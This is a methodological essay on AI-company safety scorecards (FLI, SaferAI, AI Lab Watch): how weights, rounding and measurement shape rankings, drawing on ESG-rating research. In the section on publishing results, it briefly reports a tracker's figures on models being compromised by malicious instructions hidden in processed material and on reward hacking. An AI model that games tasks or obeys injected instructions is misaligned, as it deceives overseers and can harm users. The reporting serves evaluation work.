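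With all twelve companies, τ for the same change is 0.83. Only one more pair reverses, Naver and Cohere, while the other seven companies add dozens of pairs whose order was never in doubt. An assessor could therefore make almost any ranking look stable by including a few companies that are obviously far behind. Anyone who quotes τ should also say how many pairs reversed and name the companies in them.

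τ also treats every reversal alike. Dropping any one of SaferAI's four dimensions reverses exactly four pairs, and τ stays between 0.83 and 0.86 in all four tests. Yet dropping governance changes the winner, and dropping risk analysis only reshuffles companies below third place. For a scorecard whose headline is the name of the leader, the first change is far more important.

The τ between the order under random weights and the order under equal weights averages 0.95 for FLI's July letter grades and 0.82 for SaferAI's percentages. In an average draw, about one of the 36 pairs on FLI's table reverses, as do between five and six of the 66 on SaferAI's. Lower agreement on SaferAI's table is expected, because dominance fixes the order of half its pairs, compared with 86% of FLI's.

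### Varying several choices at once

Besides weights, assessors choose how to scale scores, how to combine them and how to handle missing evidence. A ranking might stay the same when assessors alter any one of these choices but change when they alter two together.

In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) proposed a way to test indices that compare countries. Paruolo and colleagues describe the approach as an analysis of how errors from every uncertain choice carry through to the result. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the results vary, and sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices cause the variation.

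In practice, an assessor lists the options for each choice and gives each option a probability. The next step is to recompute the scorecard for many random combinations and record a result Y, such as one company's rank or its lead over another. The influence of a choice Xᵢ on its own is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when choice Xᵢ is held at one option and the other choices vary over all of theirs. If these averages differ a lot between options, the choice matters. Any variation that the choices don't explain separately comes from interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another.

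Two choices with two options each are enough to see how it works. Let Y be Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings, in percentage points:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions, equal weights | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Without governance | −3.3 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| Average | −1.2 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, the variance of the four leads is 4.34. The two row averages have a variance of 3.88, so the decision on governance accounts for about 90% of the variation. The two column averages have a variance of 0.41, so the choice of mean accounts for about 9%. Interaction accounts for the remaining 1%. To settle which company leads, it would apparently be more useful to resolve the decision on governance before the choice of mean.

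That conclusion depends on how drastic the alternatives are. If the second option lowers governance's weight to 20% instead of removing it, and gives each of the other dimensions 26.7%, Anthropic's lead is 0.1 points under the arithmetic mean and −1.4 under the geometric mean. The choice of mean then accounts for 80% of the variation and the weight for 20%. Both analyses use the same formula and company scores, but removing a dimension is a bigger change than reducing its weight, and the assessor decided which of the two to include.

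### What other rankings report

University rankings have been tested this way for longer than AI scorecards. In *Rickety numbers*, Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) examined two of the best known, the Shanghai ranking and the one from the Times Higher Education Supplement. They recomputed both under many alternative models, since the choice of indicators, weights and combining rule can affect a university's place. They concluded that inferences about individual universities and countries were unsound, but that comparisons between large regions, such as Europe, the United States and China, were more robust.

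AI scorecards have a similar pattern with far fewer entries. FLI's top three companies stay ahead of the other six under any weights, assuming the letters round down. But Saisana and colleagues would advise against trusting the published number to decide which of the December companies deserved fourth place. The analogy is limited because averaging over many universities smooths out individual errors much more than averaging over three companies does.

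Neither the Future of Life Institute (FLI) nor SaferAI includes a section in its report that recomputes the order of companies under other weights. FLI does describe its July 2026 method and limitations at length, and Stelling and colleagues discuss the subjectivity of their scores. SaferAI publishes everything an outsider needs to run the test, while FLI publishes its domain weights but gives the domain grades only as letters.

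The pluralism index for AI producers comes closer to such a test. Mushkani describes leaving out one pillar at a time and changing the indicator weights, using Kendall's τ to measure how stable the ranking is. The results section of the conference paper gives scores and coverage for the pilot companies but no value of τ. In later releases, Mushkani plans to report where ranks flip and to add confidence intervals estimated by repeatedly resampling the data.

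Missing evidence probably matters more than weights for that index. Mushkani also defines an upper bound, which counts every unknown indicator as a full success. If OpenAI's coverage of about 40% were the same in every pillar, its score could lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73. Anthropic scores 0.20 on about 28% of the indicators, which gives a range from 0.06 to 0.78 that contains all of OpenAI's. A high τ for such an index would show that the order is stable on the known evidence, but the unknown evidence could still overturn it.

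### When the alternative weights are implausible

Random weights are often ones that nobody would propose. With six domains and all combinations equally likely, the heaviest domain has 41% of the weight on average and the lightest less than 3%. With four dimensions, the heaviest averages 52%, and half of all sets give more than half the weight to a single dimension. So OpenAI's 43% in the SaferAI test is the share of these arbitrary weightings that favour OpenAI, not the probability that it has the better framework.

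An order of companies that holds under all weights, even absurd ones, also holds under sensible ones. If some weights reverse the order, an assessor still has to check whether any weights that someone would defend do so.

One remedy is to limit each domain's weight to between half and one and a half times an equal share, which is 8.3% to 25% for FLI and 12.5% to 37.5% for SaferAI. Within these limits, FLI's first four places stay the same on the July letter grades, but the order of xAI and its neighbours can change. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI remain the top two, but either can be first, and Meta can pass G42.

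Limits on the weights can also hide real disagreement. An assessor who let each weight move by only 5% of its current value would find SaferAI's ranking almost perfectly stable and could advertise it as robust. Some people also hold the extreme views that a limit excludes. In the earlier example of weighting by expected harm, a 10% chance of catastrophe gave Existential Safety 91% of the weight. Even without a limit, fewer than one in 100,000 random sets of weights for six domains would give a particular domain that much, so a simulation of ordinary size would not show what these people should conclude.

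When Existential Safety carries 91% of the weight, the July letter grades are nearly useless for ranking the companies below third place. All six of those companies have an F in that domain, and an F can stand for any score from 0 up to 0.7. A hidden difference of 0.3 points there would change the composite by 0.27, which is more than the gap between xAI and Alibaba Cloud under equal weights. Because the letters don't record such differences, the order looks stable in the test even though the real order is unknown.

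It is more useful to test weights that identifiable groups would defend. Someone who puts documented harm first might give Current Harms half the weight and the other domains 10% each. On the July letter grades, Meta then falls to sixth, behind Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and the published totals confirm this. The compromise between three camps described earlier gives a third of the weight each to catastrophe, current harms, and governance with openness. It keeps the original order, but Meta's lead over Alibaba Cloud shrinks from 0.37 to 0.07 points. Both sets of weights produce the same top three companies, but they rank Meta differently because of its record on current harms.

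All of these tests keep the scores fixed, but scores contain errors too. If one of three reviewers moved a company by a full letter in one domain, FLI's composite would change by 0.06 points, six times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in July. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about which step of their scale a passage has reached. In the July 2025 round, one criterion counted for 5% of the overall score, so moving it from 50% to 75% would have changed a company's total by 1.25 points, more than Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in the later assessment. When a gap is that small, an assessor would do better to have a second team rescore the two frameworks before testing thousands of random weights.

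## How much weights explain when scorecards disagree

A ranking can stay the same under every set of weights and still differ from another scorecard's ranking. SaferAI rates Meta above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch in July 2025 gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%. No change of weights can reconcile these scores, so different priorities alone can't explain the disagreement.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, separated three sources of disagreement between the agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for investors. Raters differ in *scope* when they cover different subjects, for example if only one looks at lobbying. They differ in *measurement* when they use different evidence for the same subject, for example if one judges a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by labour lawsuits.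 They differ in *weight* when they give the same subject a different share of the total score.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

These are the two companies' results on the three AI safety scorecards:

| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta | Domains where Google DeepMind scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, twelve frameworks | 20% | 21% | 1 of 4 |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21% | 5% | 7 of 7 |
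| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 6 of 6 |

A simple rule shows how much weights could explain. With weighted means, the ratio of two companies' composites must lie between the smallest and the largest of their ratios in single domains:

min xᵢ(a)/xᵢ(b) ≤ S(a)/S(b) ≤ max xᵢ(a)/xᵢ(b)

In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind compares best with Meta on risk treatment, where it scores 27% to Meta's 20%. Even if that dimension had all the weight, Google DeepMind's composite would be only 1.35 times Meta's, compared with four times on AI Lab Watch. Google DeepMind compares worst on governance, where it scores 11% to Meta's 15%, a ratio of 0.73.

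On AI Lab Watch, Meta scores highest relative to Google DeepMind in safety research, with 28% to Google DeepMind's 56%. Google DeepMind's overall score would therefore be at least twice Meta's under any weights. On SaferAI's scorecard, the same ratio ranges from 0.73 to 1.35, depending on the weights. The two ranges don't overlap, and rounding is too small to close the gap (own calculation). SaferAI and Stein-Perlman would therefore disagree about these companies whatever weights each chose.

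Stelling and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their focus on explicit commitments in the written frameworks. Meta's framework commits more clearly to modelling how its systems could cause a catastrophe and gives more detail on monitoring models after release. Meta's 41% for that modelling is the highest score of the twelve. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also give credit for things like research and the reports that accompany models, so the researchers see the assessments as complementary rather than contradictory.

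That explanation fits AI Lab Watch's category scores. Of the 16.4 points between Google DeepMind and Meta, 7.6 come from risk assessment, where Stein-Perlman asks whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind scores 29% in that category and Meta scores 1%. SaferAI's similarly named dimension, risk analysis and evaluation, covers whether a company has written down how much risk it will accept and what would trigger safeguards. Meta scores 27% on that dimension and Google DeepMind scores 21%.

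Research is the clearest difference in scope between the two scorecards, but removing it from AI Lab Watch doesn't bring them closer on the ratio of Google DeepMind's score to Meta's. Without research, Google DeepMind would score about 15% and Meta, which gets most of its points from research, about 1% (own calculation).

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index offers a partial check, because the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions. In the July 2026 letter grades, Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a C- in this domain, the smallest difference between them in any domain. If FLI rounds down, the domain contributes at most 0.10 points to the 0.69-point gap between their composite scores, so at least 85% of the gap comes from the other five domains (own calculation). SaferAI doesn't assess most of what those five domains cover. The near-tie on frameworks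 is weaker confirmation than it appears, because FLI's reviewers worked partly from evidence that SaferAI supplied.

The scores come from different dates, but timing probably explains little of the disagreement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 1.76 and Meta 1.06 in the same month as the AI Lab Watch figures. That 0.70-point gap is almost the same as the gap a year later.

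### What the study of ESG ratings found

Berg and colleagues had far more data than anyone has on AI companies. They obtained ratings and the underlying indicators from six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. All six had rated the same 924 firms in 2014.

The agencies' ESG ratings had an average correlation of 0.54, with pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings have a correlation of about 0.99, partly because everyone agrees that they should predict default. Among the ESG components, governance had the lowest correlation, at 0.30. A firm in the top tenth of Sustainalytics' ratings could be below average in another agency's.

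To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They created a category whenever indicators from at least two agencies described the same attribute, and kept indicators that only one agency used as separate categories. For each agency, they averaged a firm's indicators within each category to get a category score. They then estimated the non-negative weights that best reproduced each agency's ratings from these scores. The estimates accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the ratings, so a weighted sum describes most of the agencies' ratings well.

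With scores and weights for every agency, they could split the difference between two agencies' ratings of a firm, Δ, into three parts:

Δ = Δscope + Δmeasurement + Δweight

The scope part comes from categories that only one of the two agencies covers. For the measurement part, the researchers took the categories that both cover and applied one common set of weights to both agencies' scores, so that only the scores could differ. The weight part is whatever remains. The share of each source s across all the firms is then

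share of s = cov(Δₛ, Δ) / var(Δ)

which has the same form as the formula for effective weights. These are the averages over all 15 pairs of agencies, with four of the pairs:

| Agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
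| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |

KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably use similar data, so they mostly differ in what they cover. A negative share means differences in weight partly cancelled other differences.

The agencies weighted categories very differently, but this explained little of the disagreement between their scores. KLD's three heaviest categories were climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while those of Moody's ESG were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Dawes's flat maximum, where quite different weights give similar totals, may help explain this.

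The agencies' measurements differed even on matters of fact. Whether the same person is both chair and chief executive is public record, but their scores for it had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, firms that scored higher with Sustainalytics tended to score lower with Moody's ESG.

Part of the disagreement was systematic. An agency that gave a firm a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in the others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that analysts who specialise in particular firms carry a general impression from one category to the next. They also learned from S&P Global that some raters won't give a firm a good score on an indicator if it didn't answer the corresponding survey question, however well it performs.

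Weights still explained only a small share of the disagreement when the researchers changed their method, but the ranking of the other two sources, measurement and scope, was less certain. Measurement accounted for 60% of the disagreement with 26 broader categories from an accounting standards body, and it was still the largest source with data from 2017 and without KLD. In a regression-based decomposition, however, scope was as important as measurement.

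### Work since then

Some of the disagreement over measurement may start with the companies. *ESG Reporting Divergence* (Cheng, Lou and Yang, 2023) measured how much US firms' ESG reports differ and found that raters disagreed more when the reports differed more. AI companies also choose what to publish and in what form, so two careful assessors can easily end up with different evidence. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) describes scope, measurement and weight as ways of evaluating an individual firm. These three categories don't cover cases where raters compare the same firm with different competitors. This is less of a concern for FLI and SaferAI, which judge companies against an absolute standard.

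Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against making all ESG raters use the same method to reduce disagreement, because this would lock in an imperfect measure, discourage research into better ones and make manipulation easier. They also found that the ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns. The argument against a single method seems at least as strong for AI safety, where assessors still disagree about what good practice is. However, AI safety has no equivalent of stock returns for testing how much information a score contains.

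### How far the result applies to AI scorecards

The 6% figure is an average for six ESG agencies, not an estimate of the share for AI scorecards. Only five companies appear on all three AI scorecards: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Across them, the correlation is 0.72 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, 0.87 between SaferAI and FLI's July 2026 scores, and 0.94 between AI Lab Watch and FLI (own calculation). All three correlations are higher than the ESG agencies' average correlation, but in large part because Anthropic is first and xAI last on every scorecard. Adding one more company could change them considerably.

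Raters can also agree on a composite score while disagreeing about its components. Berg and colleagues found a correlation between agencies' scores of 0.53 for the environment as a whole but only 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, which suggests that some of the differences cancel when agencies add up their scores. Anthropic ranks first in both SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch, but mainly because of governance in SaferAI's and testing and research in AI Lab Watch, so the two results support each other less than they seem to.

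Scope and measurement are harder to separate for AI scorecards than for ESG ratings, because the AI scorecards have so little in common. All six ESG agencies covered ten of the categories, including water, energy and product safety. SaferAI's scores for written commitments and Stein-Perlman's scores for actual testing would differ in measurement if both were put in a single risk assessment category, but in scope if policy and practice were separate categories. Berg and colleagues faced this problem too, because no two agencies used exactly the same indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope.

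Treating omitted subjects as having a weight of zero would raise the share of the ESG disagreement attributed to weights from 6% to 44%. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this argument but keep scope and weight separate because agencies don't collect data on subjects outside their scope. The distinction matters for AI scorecards because a reader who thinks planning deserves more than 6% on AI Lab Watch can raise its weight in a spreadsheet, but one who wants SaferAI's ratings to include research has to find and score the research first.

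Weights could matter more as AI scorecards grow more alike. In the ESG study, weights explained the largest share of disagreement, 22%, between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, which cover most of the same categories. If FLI and AI Lab Watch came to use the same evidence on the same subjects, their remaining disagreement would come mainly from weights.

The ESG method also removes differences in how strict raters are, because it converts every agency's ratings to the same average and spread. If one agency gave every firm 20 points less than another did, the method would show no disagreement between them. With AI companies, people often argue about the level of the scores. An assessor who gives the best company 34% and one who gives it 80% disagree about whether the industry is safe enough, even if they rank every company in the same order.

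### Disagreement within a panel

FLI's reviewers may disagree with each other as much as the scorecards do, but outsiders can't tell because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. A domain grade of C could come from three Cs, or from an A, a C and an F.

FLI could publish a measure of agreement for each domain without revealing any reviewer's grades. Berg and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

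α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667, and the six ESG agencies reached only 0.55. With nine companies and a handful of graders, FLI's figure would be rough, but it would still show whether the panel broadly agreed or was badly split.

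Alpha wouldn't explain why reviewers disagreed, because a single letter grade per domain combines how each reviewer read the evidence with how they weighted the indicators. If reviewers also gave a quick score for each indicator, FLI could apply the same weights to everyone's scores, and any remaining differences would come from measurement.

SaferAI's published scores also hide disagreement among the researchers, because Stelling and colleagues revised them until "disagreements were minimal". Readers can't see which of the 780 judgements were difficult to agree on. If the researchers listed the criteria on which they initially disagreed, critics would know which scores to examine.

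### When to attack the weights and when the evidence

A critic who thinks a scorecard has two companies in the wrong order should first check whether other weights would reverse them. Among the five companies they share, the scorecards disagree only on whether Google DeepMind ranks above Meta and whether it ranks above OpenAI. Changing the weights on AI Lab Watch can reverse its order for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not for Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, while SaferAI and FLI both put OpenAI ahead.

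OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 32% to 13% in sharing information on risks, a category worth 8% of the total score. If that category's weight rose to about 23% and the others shrank in proportion, OpenAI would move ahead overall (own calculation; rounding puts the threshold between 19% and 27%). Someone who values openness that highly could make a real case for the change, but they would have to defend nearly tripling the weight, and Stein-Perlman could reasonably reply that he cares more about preventing scheming.

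Arguments about weights often end in a disagreement about priorities. Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weight legitimate because users of ratings also have different priorities. They are more troubled by differences in measurement, at least if ratings are supposed to rest on facts that anyone can check. A critic who finds an overlooked safety test or a misread policy can change the score without persuading anyone to change their priorities.

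A critic who thinks a scorecard ignores something important would do better to challenge what it claims to cover. SaferAI's one-point lead for Meta over Google DeepMind is a poor basis for saying that Meta is safer, but SaferAI didn't set out to measure which company is safer. Stelling and colleagues could accept everything Google DeepMind said about its testing and research without changing any scores. To challenge the scores, the company would have to show, line by line, that Stelling and colleagues misread its framework. It could also raise its scores by changing "may" to "will" in the framework.

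## Publishing the grade so that readers can use it

Most readers see only a composite score's letter grade and ranking. Even if assessors calculate the score carefully, they can mislead these readers by where they set the boundaries between letters and what they print beside the grade.

### Letters and places

The table compares the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index. FLI seems to round scores down to the next letter value. The last column shows the letter each company would have received in July if FLI had rounded to the nearest letter value instead (own calculation).

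| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score | Change in place | July letter, rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67, C+ | 2.66, C+ | −0.01 | none | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31, C+ | 2.28, C | −0.03 | none | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08, C | 2.01, C | −0.07 | none | C |
| Meta | 1.10, D | 1.32, D+ | +0.22 | up 2 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12, D | 0.88, D- | −0.24 | none | D |
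| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98, D- | 0.87, D- | −0.11 | up 2 | D |
| xAI | 1.17, D | 0.65, F | −0.52 | down 3 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02, D | 0.47, F | −0.55 | down 1 | D- |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33, F | – | – | F |

In the seven months after December, OpenAI lost 0.03 points, and FLI printed a downward arrow beside its grade. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much but got no arrow, because both of its scores were between 2.0 and 2.3, the range for a C. Letter grades can also hide large differences between companies. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ although their scores were 0.36 points apart.

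One of FLI's key findings, that three companies failed, one each from the US, China and Europe, depends on how FLI rounds. If it rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would fail, and the failing grades would no longer illustrate a global problem, even though the scores would be the same.

It's hard to say why OpenAI's grade fell. FLI added two indicators between the editions, but both are in Current Harms, where OpenAI's grade rose from C- to C. Its grades fell in Risk Assessment, governance and Information Sharing, where the indicators stayed the same. The panel also shrank from eight reviewers to seven, as two left and Robert Trager joined. The reviewers may have responded to something OpenAI did, or the new panel may be a little stricter, and readers can't tell which from the published grades.

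FLI could change a letter only when the score passes the boundary by some margin, such as 0.05. OpenAI would then have kept its C+, and Meta, which cleared the boundary for a D+ by 0.02, would have kept its D. But two companies with the same score could then have different letters because their previous letters differed.

Places in the ranking are even less informative. Alibaba Cloud rose two places although its score fell. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, but DeepSeek dropped only one place while xAI dropped three, a fall that FLI listed among its key findings. Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud, with a score of 0.88 to 0.87, and one reviewer could reverse their order by changing a single grade.

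Anthropic's score changed the least in the table, by 0.01, but its domain grades changed the most. All six changed, four of them upwards. Its grade for Risk Assessment fell from B to C+. OpenAI's did too, so although FLI reports that OpenAI "now leads" in that domain, OpenAI's grade is lower than it was in December.

### What the press reported

Journalists mostly reported letter grades and rankings. Axios gave no decimal scores in July, but it noted that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, opened with which companies had moved up or down, and it put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of FLI's table. On the day of the December release, Jain (2025) reported a C for OpenAI and a C- for Google DeepMind, apparently from the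 previous edition. The new grades were C+ and C.

Writers can also easily turn a first-place ranking into a claim about safety itself. In July, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) introduced Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. The experts had given its practices a C+. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, printing the decimals and explaining that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

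Publishers share the blame with journalists. FLI's own press release for the July 2025 edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), led with a change in the rankings. Journalists can report more than the total if a domain result is striking enough. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) took both its headline and its main point from the row of Ds and Fs for Existential Safety.

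### The case for one grade and against it

A single grade gets attention because a company's staff, customers and critics can all repeat a C+, while few would repeat six separate domain grades. That attention serves the Future of Life Institute's aim of creating reputational pressure to counterbalance the commercial rewards for moving fast.

The grade is also easy for buyers to use, at least as a first filter. eWEEK recommends the index for comparing how vendors govern themselves, but also tells procurement teams to ask for current test results, independent testing, incident-response procedures, monitoring after deployment and explanations of any changed safety commitments. Buyers who collect all of this have little further use for the grade.

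A score such as 2.66 is an average of letter grades from a few people, so it is less precise than its two decimal places make it look. An average can also hide a failing domain. Readers can't tell from Meta's overall D+ that it received an F for Existential Safety. If an assessor doesn't want a floor or cap, which would change the grade, the simplest remedy is to print the lowest domain grade beside the overall one: "D+ overall, F for Existential Safety".

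Stein-Perlman has doubts about the numbers on AI Lab Watch, but he publishes them because he knows of no better substitute and no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers says readers can use them to decide where to look, usually where companies' scores differ most or are unusually high or low.

That is a good argument for scores in individual categories but a much weaker one for the total, because a reader can't tell from a total of 27% which category to open. Anders Lindström's complaint that basing a score on guesswork is silly applies to both, but a reader can check a guess about one category against the evidence beneath it.

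### Other ways to publish the result

Assessors don't have to choose between a single grade and a hundred pages of evidence. Applied to Meta's results in July 2026, the main options look like this:

| Form | What a reader sees | What a reader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One grade | D+ | The F for Existential Safety |
| Profile of domain grades | D+, D-, C-, F, D+, D+ | Whether Meta is ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall |
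| Range of ranks | 4th to 6th | How poor a score can still earn fourth place |
| Tier | Below the top three, above the other five | How far Meta is from either group |
| Weights set by readers | 4th with equal weights, 6th with half the weight on Current Harms | What other readers see |

A profile is the best choice for anyone with a particular concern. It also helps readers judge a company's objections. Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That could be a fair objection to the indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users, which may remove them). It applies much less to Mistral's F for governance, where the indicators concern company structure and whistleblowing.

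Some publishers leave out the total. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a tracker by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, one benchmark at a time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes, which compromised it 2.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% for reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. A single average for Google would hide both results, which concern different models and different failures. Without a total, readers must decide for themselves which of the 17 benchmarks matter.

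Tiers are a good compromise when small gaps mean little. Sabina Nong of FLI described the December results as two clusters, according to The American Bazaar, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in front and five companies on the next tier. That grouping fits the scores, since third and fourth place were 0.91 points apart while the bottom five were all within 0.19 points of each other. FLI still ranked those five individually.

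To draw tiers by a rule, assessors need to estimate the error in the scores. Suppose three reviewers grade each of six domains, and each grade has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The composite averages 18 grades, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √18 = 0.12. The error in the difference between two companies has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.17. Two companies with the same true score would therefore differ by less than 0.33 points about 95% of the time.

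With that margin, the July results put Anthropic alone in the top tier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the second, and Meta in the third. The other five don't form clear tiers. For example, Z.ai's 0.23-point lead over xAI and xAI's 0.18-point lead over DeepSeek are both too small to separate the companies, but Z.ai's 0.41-point lead over DeepSeek is large enough. An accurate table would list, for each company, the others that the assessors can't reliably separate from it. The 0.5 is invented, but FLI could replace it with a figure based on its reviewers' grades. Assessors should also put two companies in the same tier if someone would defend weights that reverse their order.

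### Letting readers set the weights

The OECD has published a score with adjustable weights since 2011. Its Better Life Index compares countries on 11 dimensions of well-being, such as health, housing and income. Readers rate each dimension from 0 to 10, starting from a default of 5, and the site divides each rating by the total of all the ratings:

wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

If a reader gives knowledge and skills a 10 and leaves the other ten dimensions at 5, knowledge and skills has a weight of 10/60, or 16.7%, and each of the others 8.3%.

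The OECD's website lets readers set their own weights for well-being, partly so that the OECD doesn't have to choose them. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) explains that the OECD's regular report on well-being uses a dashboard of separate indicators because combining them involves controversial choices and some of the necessary statistics don't exist. The website also shows the OECD what its users value. By the end of 2017 the site had received more than eight million visits, and over 130,000 users had shared their weights. Health, education and life satisfaction mattered most to them. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and older users gave more to health and personal safety.

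An AI scorecard could collect the same information, although the people who share their weights would be a self-selected group. The design of the sliders would also limit what they could express. With FLI's six domains, a reader who raised Current Harms to 10 and left the rest at 5 would give it 29% of the total weight, but Alibaba Cloud passes Meta only when Current Harms has at least 38%. Lowering the other five to 2 would give Current Harms 50% and put Meta sixth (own calculation).

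When readers set weights with sliders, they tend to judge how important each domain is without considering how far apart the companies are in it. A site could reduce this problem by showing what one grade point means in each domain and updating the trade-off rates as the reader moves a slider. It would still need a default setting, and journalists would probably report whatever ranking the default produced. Adjustable weights are a useful addition to a published result, but the assessors still have to defend their own set of weights.

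### What companies gain from a better grade

A company that wants a higher score has a reason to start with the improvements that earn the most for the least money. Under a weighted mean, the measure to compare is

gain per unit of cost = wᵢ × Δxᵢ / cᵢ

where Δxᵢ is the number of points the company can realistically gain in domain i and cᵢ is what they cost. In this invented example, security has twice the weight of disclosure:

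| Improvement | Weight of domain | Gain in domain | Gain in composite | Cost | Gain per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish policies and system prompts | 15% | 20 points | 3.0 points | $0.2 million | 15 |
| Pay for an independent audit | 20% | 15 points | 3.0 points | $1 million | 3 |
| Protect model weights from expert thieves | 30% | 20 points | 6.0 points | $60 million | 0.1 |

Security adds the most to the composite, but a company that cares only about its score would improve security last. Raising security's weight can't fix this, because it would have to be 300 times the weight of disclosure for security to add as many points per dollar as publishing documents.

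The incentive weakens over time, since a company can publish its policies only once and must then take harder steps to earn more points. Companies also have other reasons to protect their models, such as keeping them from competitors. Still, assessors can improve the incentive by giving credit for a security policy only if an outsider has confirmed that the company follows it, or by listing easy steps such as signatures separately and leaving them out of the composite.

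In December, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". It suggested signing the EU's code of practice to four companies and completing its own survey to three. The July list has the same introduction but harder recommendations, such as that Anthropic restore its pause commitments. FLI also gives companies credit for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence, which FLI had recruited public figures to sign. If the ten indicators in Information Sharing counted equally, the survey and the statement together would make up 3.3% of the composite (own calculation).

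### Evidence that companies respond

Meta is the clearest case of a company following FLI's advice. FLI told it in December to complete the survey, Meta did so for the July edition, and its grade for Information Sharing rose from D- to D+. But if the ten indicators counted equally, going from no credit to full credit on the survey would account for at most about 0.07 of the 0.22 points that Meta gained. Completing the survey also shows that a company cares about the index, but it isn't evidence that the company's models are safer.

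Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half the companies had taken part. He had earlier told Kulp that Google's openness about its whistleblower policy was an example of improvement. These claims come from the index's publisher, and the share of companies that answered fell from five of eight in December to five of nine in July, because xAI dropped out and the newly added Mistral didn't respond. Google DeepMind's governance grade was a C- in both editions.

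Several companies have published or extended their safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute itself links this to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. Over the same period, leading companies weakened their pledges to pause. Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in July, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39 (own calculation). The index may still have an effect, since the companies might have done worse without it, and the panel may have become stricter.

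There is no independent evidence that a scorecard caused a company to change a safety practice. Internal documents or staff testimony could provide it. Researchers could also compare practices that FLI grades with similar practices that it doesn't grade. If companies improved their whistleblowing policies but not equally easy measures outside the index, the index would be a more convincing explanation for the improvement.

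### Changing the weights between editions

Assessors will sometimes have good reasons to change their weights, but readers then can't tell whether a company's score moved because of the company or because of the method. The remedy is to recompute the previous edition with the new weights and publish both series. The total change then splits into two parts:

new score − old score = (new score − old results under the new method) + (old results under the new method − old score)

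The first part comes from new domain scores and the second from the new method. Suppose FLI had raised Current Harms to a third of the composite in July and divided the rest equally between the other five domains. Based on the printed letters, Meta's averages would be:

| Weights | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.88 | 1.05 | +0.17 |
| One third on Current Harms | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

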